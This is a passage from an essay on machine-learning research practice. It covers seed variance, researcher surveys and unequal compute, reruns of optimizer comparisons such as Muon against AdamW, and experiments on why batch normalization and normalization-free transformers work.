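Here n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation of the score between seeds, and δ is the gain. The constant 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5 percent significance level. The two requirements imply that σ is about 5 points. With four seeds, the smallest gain that meets this standard is 2σ, or 10 points. Kinds of training whose scores vary less between seeds need fewer runs, but halving the gain always quadruples the number of runs needed. In Türkoğlu's sample, none of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentions a second run, but repeating the full training of a large model would double its cost.

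Recht (2025) opposes compulsory significance tests and thinks that rules about error bars miss the point. In *Standard error of what now*, he complains that the NeurIPS checklist requires authors to disclose the assumptions behind their error bars but does not require them to release code. He asks whether anyone believes that the switch to RMSNorm, a simpler normalization layer, or SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function, had a deep statistical grounding. His question is a good reason not to treat the number of seeds as a measure of progress. Critics could also use these two components as examples for claim (b), because wide adoption does not explain why something works.

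Code sharing, which Recht considers more important, did increase quickly for a time. Joelle Pineau reported in a presentation on reproducibility at NeurIPS that under half of the papers at the 2018 conference linked to code, compared with 75 percent in 2019.

### What papers praise and what researchers believe

Researchers also reveal their priorities in how they promote their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. They labelled each sentence in the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion with the qualities praised in it. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalization in 89 percent and novelty, the sixth most common value, in 77 percent. Understanding for researchers was one of the 59 values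 they identified, but was not in the top six.

Authors praise performance more often than understanding, but this doesn't mean they neglect understanding. A single sentence is enough to count a paper under either heading, and the same paper can count under both. "Performance" combines three original labels, including accuracy and state-of-the-art results. It includes a sentence calling for "examining why this combination of priors results in superior performance", which is a request for an explanation. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (a kappa of 0.45), but they agreed well on which values were most common overall. Part of the sample predates the rush into deep learning.

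Birhane and colleagues found that 84 percent of papers praised efficiency, but only 15 percent of those valued using few resources. More often, efficiency meant being able to train something larger. This gives some support to Donoho's complaint about the lack of credit for methods that need fewer resources.

Many researchers are critical of their field's direction when asked directly. The most recent large survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), gathered 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 76 percent thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Someone can share this forecast and still believe that large experiments teach researchers a great deal.

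An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), asked about research practice itself. It was conducted in May and June 2022 among specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The analysis covers 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each one.

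| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent architecture research is on the wrong track | 37% | 38% |
| Scaling existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The percentages leave out people who did not take a side. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, and many respondents found out about the survey through Twitter.

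Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have measured only opinion, and "dubious scientific value" can mean anything from a badly tuned baseline to a trivial question. Many respondents disliked benchmarks, but most thought architecture research was on the right track. They were more critical of work aimed at explanation, and half said that most research on building explainable models had gone wrong. They also overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling by 30 percentage points, so their impressions of the field as a whole deserve some caution.

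### Who can run the experiments

Good experimental practice requires compute, and most academics have little of it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In the same year, companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

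With four processors of the kind Hugging Face used, a single test run for SmolLM3 would take about three days. Training two versions of the network with 16 seeds each would then take 96 days. All the ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 would take more than four and a half years on the same processors.

Smaller experiments can still be influential. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences and estimated computing power from the largest set of GPUs that each paper reported. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable figures, the fifth that used the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the total each year but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other factors, they found that papers with ten times the computing power ranked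 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

These figures don't include how long the GPUs ran. Many papers don't report their hardware at all, although the share giving both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2025. Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper explains anything. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory with a few GPUs can do work that others use, including controlled tests on small networks.

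The companies still decide whether to run controlled tests at the largest scale. Türkoğlu suspects that they would rather spend the compute on improving the models they release, though the audit did not measure motives.

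## Comparisons repeated with equal tuning

An audit can count the comparisons developers left out, but to learn how those would have turned out, someone has to rerun the old and new methods and tune both equally well. If claim (a) is right, many published gains should shrink or vanish in these reruns. Researchers have done them in several branches of the field since 2017, and many gains did shrink, though some survived.

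### How extra trials create a gain

Suppose two methods both score 70 points on average, and chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An inventor trains the new method 100 times and the baseline 10 times, varying settings that make no real difference, and reports the best score of each. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The baseline therefore gets about 70.8 and the new method about 71.3, so the extra trials alone make the new method look about half a point better.

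The new method will also win 91 percent of such comparisons, because all 110 runs are equally likely to be the best and 100 of them use the new method.

The inventor can detect a false gain of this sort by retraining both chosen settings several times with fresh seeds, since both will then average about 70. But fresh seeds do not help when the settings really differ in quality. If 100 trials were enough to find a good learning rate for the new method and 10 were too few for the baseline, the new method will keep its lead however many seeds are used, and a significance test will confirm it. The only remedy is to search as thoroughly for the baseline's settings. This supports Recht's view that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors.

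### The first reruns

The retuned language model that Lipton and Steinhardt cited comes from a 2017 paper by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. They compared the LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, with two newer designs. Neither newer design kept its lead on the two word-level benchmarks once all three were tuned by the same automatic method. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, which learns to make images by trying to fool a second network. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 paper.

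Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reran more than a dozen loss functions for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed more than twice the accuracy of decade-old methods. Under equal conditions, the improvement was marginal at best. Tests of automated architecture search against plain random search were similarly disappointing.

Narang and colleagues (2021) tried several dozen changes to the transformer, the attention-based network behind most language models, and most brought no meaningful improvement. RMSNorm and SwiGLU, the two components whose statistical grounding Recht doubted, were among those that helped. However, Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the training settings fixed, so a change that needed its own learning rate was unlikely to show a benefit. Their rerun therefore probably underrated some new methods that the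 original papers had overrated.

### Optimizers for language models

The most thorough reruns compare optimizers. The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers whose inventors or advocates claimed that they train language models faster than AdamW. Eight of the claims were for a 2× speedup, where AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss.

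Several of these papers used an AdamW baseline with settings copied from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the baseline's learning rate, it trained a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast. Poor tuning of the baseline could therefore account for all of a typical claimed speedup.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by the same procedure. They varied one setting at a time while holding the rest fixed, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, and for six more they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted. To measure an optimizer's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of text and used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match that optimizer's loss.

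| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Remeasured, up to 520 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | none of any significance |
| MARS | 2× | below 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | below 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3× |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4×. SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison, and their claim came closest to the remeasured value, as claim (a) would predict. Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and transform the whole update at once, while AdamW scales each weight's update separately. All the matrix-based optimizers did better than the others, so the rerun also found a real difference that the inflated claims had obscured.

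A comparison of two optimizers can be unfair even when both use the same settings. Lion, another rival to AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so any shared value puts one of them at a disadvantage. Even a tuned baseline can be weak for an unrelated reason. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been.

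Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours, and got a different ranking. AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW, came first in most settings. At 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS were well ahead of Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon well ahead of MARS.

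Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each weight update. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours optimizers that average the noise away. The most carefully tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 131,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Batch size can't explain the result at 720 million weights, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues point there to their own higher learning rates and to a separate learning rate for part of the network under Muon. Both teams tuned seriously and still disagreed, which is a reason not to treat any single ranking as final.

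Semenov and colleagues also tried to reproduce SOAP's advantage in a setting close to the one its inventors used. After they raised the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW outperformed SOAP. Even the best baseline in the table could be improved somewhat.

A much smaller experiment found that the baseline's shape can matter as much as its learning rate. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares ordinary tiny language models with ones whose weights take only three values, in 98 runs on one laptop that took about 40 hours in total. Keeping the baseline's shape fixed reversed the conclusion about which architecture was better, and using a single untuned learning rate reversed another, about whether it helps to start from an ordinary trained model. The networks had only 60,000 weights, so these results may not apply to useful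 models.

### Whether the gain shrinks with size

Wen and colleagues found that the gain left after correcting inflated claims was small where training is most expensive. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1×. Muon still reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW, but this no longer helped on benchmarks, where Muon averaged 66.98 and AdamW 67.15. Their fitted formula predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and the shortest training length they studied.

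Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They copied the model shapes that Wen and colleagues had used, tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, and adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by rules partly derived from theory. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the settings constant, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup fell below 1.1× for the largest model.

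That figure is suspiciously close to the one from Wen and colleagues, who extrapolated their settings for 1.2 billion weights from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at that size, but only for AdamW. If the extrapolation was less accurate for Muon, their comparison disadvantaged the new method, the opposite of the usual mistake. Small tuning errors can have this effect because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 percent difference in compute.

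Their experiment doesn't settle the matter because it used about 20 tokens of text per weight, while the 1.1× figure comes from training on eight times as much. Evidence from larger models favours a lasting gain. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report that both optimizers consistently beat AdamW on NVIDIA's models with several billion weights, trained on trillions of tokens. These runs used far more text than the forecast for 7 billion weights assumed, so they don't directly contradict it, but they show that the advantage need not disappear at that scale.

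### Muon and the speed contests

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting model in 2024 had 124 million weights and took 45 minutes, and by January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, reached after dozens of failed experiments.

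The optimizer changes how strongly a layer moves in different directions. Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix, and any such matrix M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V contain independent directions, and Σ contains the strength of each. If one direction has strength 10 and another 0.1, plain gradient descent moves a hundred times further along the first. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength near 1.

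Computing this exactly would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and applies a short formula five times. The formula changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The result only roughly approximates 1, but weak and strong directions end up much closer together. Muon updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW updates the other weights.

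*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) claims that its optimizer has ">30% extra sample efficiency", meaning that training without it takes over 30 percent more data to reach the same result. Keller Jordan argues that open contests solve the problem of weak baselines. In an ordinary paper, researchers choose and tune the baseline themselves, and gain nothing by making it strong. In a contest, the baseline is the current record, and any rival who tunes it better can take the record without inventing anything. One entrant improved Muon's own result this way, cutting the steps it needed from 3,325 to 3,250 with better hyperparameters alone.

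The reruns give this argument some support. An efficiency gain of 30 percent corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3×, which is what Wen and colleagues measured on small models. The 2× claim came from a later paper by Liu and colleagues, not from the contest. Developers have also used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, so an idea tested in runs of a few minutes carried over to that scale.

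Contests like the NanoGPT speedrun still have limits. An entrant may change the architecture and the optimizer together, which makes it hard to tell how much each helped. The runs are also very short, and the contest rewards making them shorter, so it is unlikely to reveal flaws that matter more in longer training. Semenov and colleagues found that several optimizers that beat AdamW in short training lost much of their lead in longer training. The original Muon, for example, applied no weight decay to the matrices it updated. Semenov and colleagues found that adding it made a large difference, and that for most optimizers, leaving it out did more harm the longer they trained.

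Records also come from many trials. AI agents run by Prime Intellect used about 10,000 runs to lower the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in a version of the contest that fixes the architecture. If 10,000 runs differed only by chance, the best would be nearly four standard deviations better than the average, so an improvement of only 60 steps needs to be confirmed with new seeds.

### Equal data, equal time or equal effort

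Even when tuning is fair, researchers must decide what to make equal between the methods. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers. The researchers tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task. They then trained the chosen settings with five seeds, giving both optimizers the same starting weights and order of examples, and looked at the test data only after making every other decision.

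With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language because Muon's calculations took up 56 to 70 percent of its training time. The comparison used a basic implementation on one processor. The slowdown is much smaller in large models with optimized programs, but it doesn't always disappear. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generation networks of 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon reached a lower loss at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the intermediate losses in less time.

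The amount of tuning also affected the result. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the effect of trying only some of the 23 candidates. With one candidate chosen at random, the average loss over a run would be 13.7 percent worse than the best available for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW. With ten, the gaps would fall to 0.7 and 0.1 percent. A researcher who drops a new optimizer after one try may have picked a poor setting.

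In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 entries in AlgoPerf, a benchmark with nine tasks ranging from speech recognition to predicting the properties of molecules. Each entry had to use one group of settings for all nine tasks, and its score depended on how quickly it reached a target on each. Schedule-Free AdamW won. It averages the weights during training so researchers don't have to plan how the learning rate falls.

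The runner-up was called AdEMAMix, but its long-term average of gradients was set to phase in over 500,000 steps. No task lasted much more than 113,000 steps, so the average never had a meaningful effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the average came twelfth. Anyone who saw only the names and scores would have wrongly credited the average for the runner-up's result.

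In a separate test, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four optimizers. Muon was the fastest when they picked the best setting for each task, but it fell slightly behind NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, when they had to use one setting for all nine tasks. In the main contest, two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42, and about four-fifths of the difference came from their hyperparameters. On this benchmark, the choice of hyperparameters for Muon could matter as much as the decision to use it.

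Results from one kind of network do not necessarily apply to another. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests optimizers on networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. On two of its four datasets, no optimizer beat a tuned AdamW, and on a third the winning margins were tiny. On the fourth, a large text dataset, Muon and a version of MARS won clearly. Schedule-Free, the AlgoPerf winner, came last on every task.

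### Reasoning scores and the luck of the draw

Scores on tests of mathematical reasoning also vary by chance, which retuning alone cannot fix. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a new seed can change several answers. AIME'24, taken from an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on their benchmarks. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

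They then retested published models with the same software, settings suited to each model, and ten seeds on the small tests. Several developers had started from the same small DeepSeek model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
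| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent. In the retest, Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points on AIME'24 was smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had made robust progress across the benchmarks. That seems a little harsh on FastCuRL, whose lead was more than three times its standard error on AIME'24 and more than twice its standard error on the newer test. But these standard errors cover only the randomness in how a model chooses words, not the choice of questions or the variation between training runs.

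Other gains held up well. On MATH500, a larger test, reinforcement learning raised one untuned Qwen model's score from 64.3 to as much as 79.4, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. Training on worked solutions from stronger models also gave consistent improvements. All these results are for small open models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much larger reinforcement learning runs used to train current systems.

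A published gain can also be real but smaller than reported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reruns methods meant to stop language models from stating falsehoods. None fully reproduced its published results, but all except two followed the original trend. One of those two, FAITH, had to be rebuilt without one of its five training stages, which may explain why it failed.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

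Equal tuning can change how whole architectures compare. After 2020, transformers overtook convolutional networks on image benchmarks, but their designers had also introduced longer training and new ways of varying the images. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) used similar training methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with no change to the network. They then modernized the design step by step, without adding attention, and the result matched or slightly beat a leading transformer with similar size and computational requirements.

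Some researchers thought that transformers would still outperform convolutional networks when both were trained on far more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, tested this by training convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 processor hours. After further training on ImageNet, the networks performed about as well as published transformers with similar compute, and the best reached 90.4 percent accuracy. The researchers took the transformers' scores from earlier papers instead of training those models again. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the apparent advantage of transformers in image classification came from compute, data and training recipes. They do not show whether the same is true of language.

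Repeating a comparison with equal tuning can show that two architectures perform alike, or that a gain is real, without showing why. Muon's advantage at equal data has held up in several careful reruns, yet researchers still disagree about its cause. People usually justify Muon by its resemblance to methods that use the curvature of the loss. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report that updates with random or inverted singular values work just as well as Muon's updates, whose singular values are nearly equal. If they are right, the gain is real but the usual explanation for it is wrong. They had to change the singular values to find this out, because Muon would beat AdamW in another rerun whether or not the usual explanation was correct.

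## Experiments that ask why a component works

Claim (b), about components that researchers adopt without knowing why they work, calls for experiments like the one Shumaylov and colleagues ran on Muon. Batch normalization has the longest record of such experiments, and researchers have proposed at least six explanations for why it works.

### What an ablation can show

Suppose a network loses three points of accuracy when a researcher removes its normalization layers. The layers evidently matter in that network, at those settings. But removing them also changes the sizes of the activations (the numbers passing between layers) and gradients, the range of usable learning rates and the amount of noise in training. Any one of these changes could explain the drop, so the ablation can't show which explanation is right.

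An ablation can also miss a part's importance when another part does the same job. Fixup is a method for training very deep networks without normalization. One step sets certain weights to zero at the start, and another shrinks the remaining ones. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found that either step was enough on its own, because both make the layers' outputs small. Someone who removed one step at a time would see no harm and might discard both, and then very deep networks would not train.

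To test why batch normalization works, some researchers kept the layers and disrupted a supposed cause of their benefit. Others removed the layers and reintroduced only the supposed cause.

### Batch normalization and shifting inputs

For each unit, batch normalization takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the unit's values across a batch of training examples and computes

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),  y = γx̂ + β

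The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β during training. If a unit's values for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the weights feeding the unit triple, its values become 6, 12, 18 and 24, but the normalized values stay the same.

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the speedup to reduced internal covariate shift, the change in later layers' inputs whenever earlier layers update their weights. Later layers have to adjust to these changes, and fixing the mean and variance of their inputs should leave them less to adjust to. The argument is plausible because researchers already knew that normalizing a network's original inputs speeds up training.

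Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in the inputs to each layer. They trained a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise with a non-zero mean after each batch normalization layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs shifted constantly. The noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one and much better than a network with no normalization, even though its layer inputs were less stable than those of the unnormalized network.

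The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all, so shifting inputs can do harm. But batch normalization helped here even though the inputs were unstable, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy had said that it helps by keeping them stable.

The mean and variance may not be the right measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second one. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, computed the gradient again and measured the difference. By this measure, batch normalization left the shift about the same or made it worse. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the unnormalized version had almost no shift, while in the normalized version the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated. The normalized version still reached a much lower loss.

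Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. The gradient then remains a good guide over a longer step, so training tolerates higher learning rates. Early in training, the gradient changed by nearly a hundred times less along the direction of a step when the network had batch normalization. They also proved a bound on the gradient with respect to one unit's outputs over a batch of m examples:

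‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − ⟨1, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, x̂⟩²/m)

Here L̂ is the loss with batch normalization and L the loss without it. The subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would move all the outputs together or stretch them, and normalization cancels both changes. For the four values above, with γ = 1 and an unnormalized gradient of (1, 1, 1, −1), the squared gradient is 4 and the subtracted terms are 1 and 1.8. Dividing the remaining 1.2 by the variance of 5 gives a bound of 0.24.

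The theorem is weaker support than the noise experiment. It compares two networks with identical weights at a single moment. For a unit whose outputs barely vary, dividing by a small σ² can also make the bound larger than the original gradient. Santurkar and colleagues found that other normalization methods gave similar smoothness and performance, which fits their explanation. But they did not change the smoothness while holding everything else fixed, so they refuted the old explanation more firmly than they established the new one.

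Other accounts start from the fact that the size of the weights feeding a normalized unit does not affect its output. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes part of the benefit to learning the length and direction of the weights separately. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate for such weights still approaches a point where the gradient is zero, at about the best speed guaranteed for a well-tuned rate. Tripling the weights divides their gradient by three, so a step with the same learning rate changes their direction only a ninth as much. Steps that are too large make the weights grow, and larger weights then change direction more slowly. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, derived the largest learning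 rate at which a normalized network should converge, and their experiments supported it. These accounts may all be true, so it is hard to say which effect matters most.

### Learning rates and depth

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues argued in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) that most of the benefit of batch normalization comes from the higher learning rate it allows. They used a 110-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their outputs to a running total. With batch normalization, it trained at a rate of 0.1 in 165 passes through the data. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001 and train for about 2,400 passes, and the accuracy was worse. When they trained the normalized network at that lower rate for just as long, it did no better than the unnormalized one. A rate of 0.003 gave results in between.

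They also looked at why the unnormalized network needed such small steps. During a step that ruined training, activations in the later layers grew far larger than those in the earlier ones. Even before training, the network predicted the same class for almost every image. A single batch normalization layer at the end allowed learning rates of up to 0.03 and produced about two-thirds of the total improvement in accuracy.

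De and Smith, at DeepMind, disagreed that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing higher learning rates. They tuned the learning rate for a 16-layer residual network, with and without normalization, at many batch sizes. With small batches, the best rates for the two versions were similar and well below the largest stable rate, yet the normalized network was still more accurate. The higher rates that normalization allows helped only with large batches.

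They traced the main benefit of normalization to its effect on the running total to which each block adds its output. At the start of training, an unnormalized block's output has the same variance as its input, the current total, so each block doubles the total's variance and ten blocks multiply it by 1,024. When each block normalizes its input, its output has a variance of about 1 regardless of the total's size, and the total's variance grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. The hundredth block then contributes about 1 percent of the variance. Most blocks in a deep network therefore change the total very little at first, and gradients pass through the network without exploding or vanishing.

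If this is the reason, shrinking the blocks' outputs should work without any normalization. De and Smith put a learnable multiplier at the end of every block, much like the hypothetical damper with s = 1/√depth, and varied its starting value. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the learning rate tuned for each entry, where d is the number of blocks.

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
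|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| Total divided by √2 after each block | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

The last row is the most informative control. Dividing the total by √2 stops its variance from growing, but each block still contributes half of that variance. The deep network fails anyway, so keeping activations from exploding is not enough, and each block's contribution also has to be small relative to the total.

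This probably also explains the conflict with Bjorck and colleagues. Their network had 110 layers, deep enough that training without normalization started badly and therefore needed a tiny learning rate. With a multiplier starting at 1/√d, De and Smith could train a 1,000-layer network at a learning rate of 0.5.

### Putting the benefits back

With the multiplier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still slightly lower than with batch normalization. On ImageNet, with batches of 4,096 images, it was 70.8 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for batch normalization. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) listed four benefits of batch normalization from earlier research and provided a substitute for each.

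| What batch normalization does | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Keeps blocks small relative to the running total | Scaling factors calculated in advance |
| Stops average activations from drifting away from zero | Incoming weights that average zero for each unit |
| Adds noise that reduces overfitting | Randomly switching off units and blocks in training |
| Allows high learning rates with large batches | Limiting each gradient relative to its weights |

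A designer can calculate the scaling factors before training. If every block adds 0.04 to the variance, a variance that starts at 1 reaches 2 after 25 blocks, so the designer knows how much to shrink each block's input. During training, the program limits each unit's gradient in proportion to the size of its weights. With a threshold of 0.01, if a unit's weights have size 10, the program scales any gradient larger than 0.1 down to 0.1.

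In *Normalizer-Free Networks*, a talk about this work, De (2021) checked the first two substitutes in a 600-layer network. At the start of training, the activations almost exactly matched those under batch normalization. The networks without normalization reached a lower training loss but did worse on new images until the researchers added the random switching-off, as one would expect if batch normalization had been reducing overfitting.

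With batches of 1,024 images, these networks matched comparable batch-normalized ones on ImageNet. Limiting the gradients extended this result to batches of 4,096. The largest model reached 86.5 percent accuracy, then a record for training without extra data. That model also used a different architecture and varied the training images differently, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about normalization. De also reported that the zero-average weights worked poorly with depthwise convolutions, which process each channel of an image separately.

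### Transformers without normalization layers

Transformers mostly use layer normalization or a simpler variant, RMSNorm. Both rescale each token's activations independently of the rest of the batch, so they don't add the noise that comes from batch averages, and an explanation of why batch normalization works may not apply to them.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, a paper whose authors include LeCun, plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in three trained transformers. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. For any single token the relationship is a straight line, but tokens with widely spread values get a flatter line, and together the lines squash extreme values. The researchers replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh:

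y = γ tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape and requires no averages. The network learns the single number α. In language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss was within 0.01 of the normalized version's and equal to it in the two largest models.

The researchers then removed tanh from an image transformer but kept the learned scaling factor α, and training collapsed after reaching 61.0 percent accuracy. The model reached 82.5 percent with tanh and 82.2 percent with a cruder squashing function. Keeping tanh but fixing α instead of learning it lowered accuracy to 81.1 percent. During training, α closely followed one divided by the spread of the activations, so the network was learning a rough version of the scaling that normalization calculates.

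They also tried De and Smith's multiplier on the same image transformer, tuning the learning rate separately. The transformer reached only 74.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.3 percent with layer normalization. Dynamic Tanh also did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization in the older residual networks. The explanation that works for one kind of network therefore doesn't fully account for the other.

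In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which features of the S-curve matter by changing one at a time in an image transformer. Training failed when they shifted the curve two units off center or flattened it for three units on either side of zero. It also failed with a straight line, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2 percent accuracy. Curves that rose and then fell scored 80.7 to 81.6 percent, while their steadily rising counterparts scored 82.3 to 82.6 percent.

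Up to this point the work is explanatory. The researchers then tested many curves with all the right properties and chose the one that scored best. This was the error function, which is similar to tanh and scored 82.8 percent. It had a higher training loss than layer normalization in every model they measured, so they suggested that fixed curves help by limiting overfitting. They don't explain why the error function beats tanh, and stretching tanh to resemble it closed only part of the gap.

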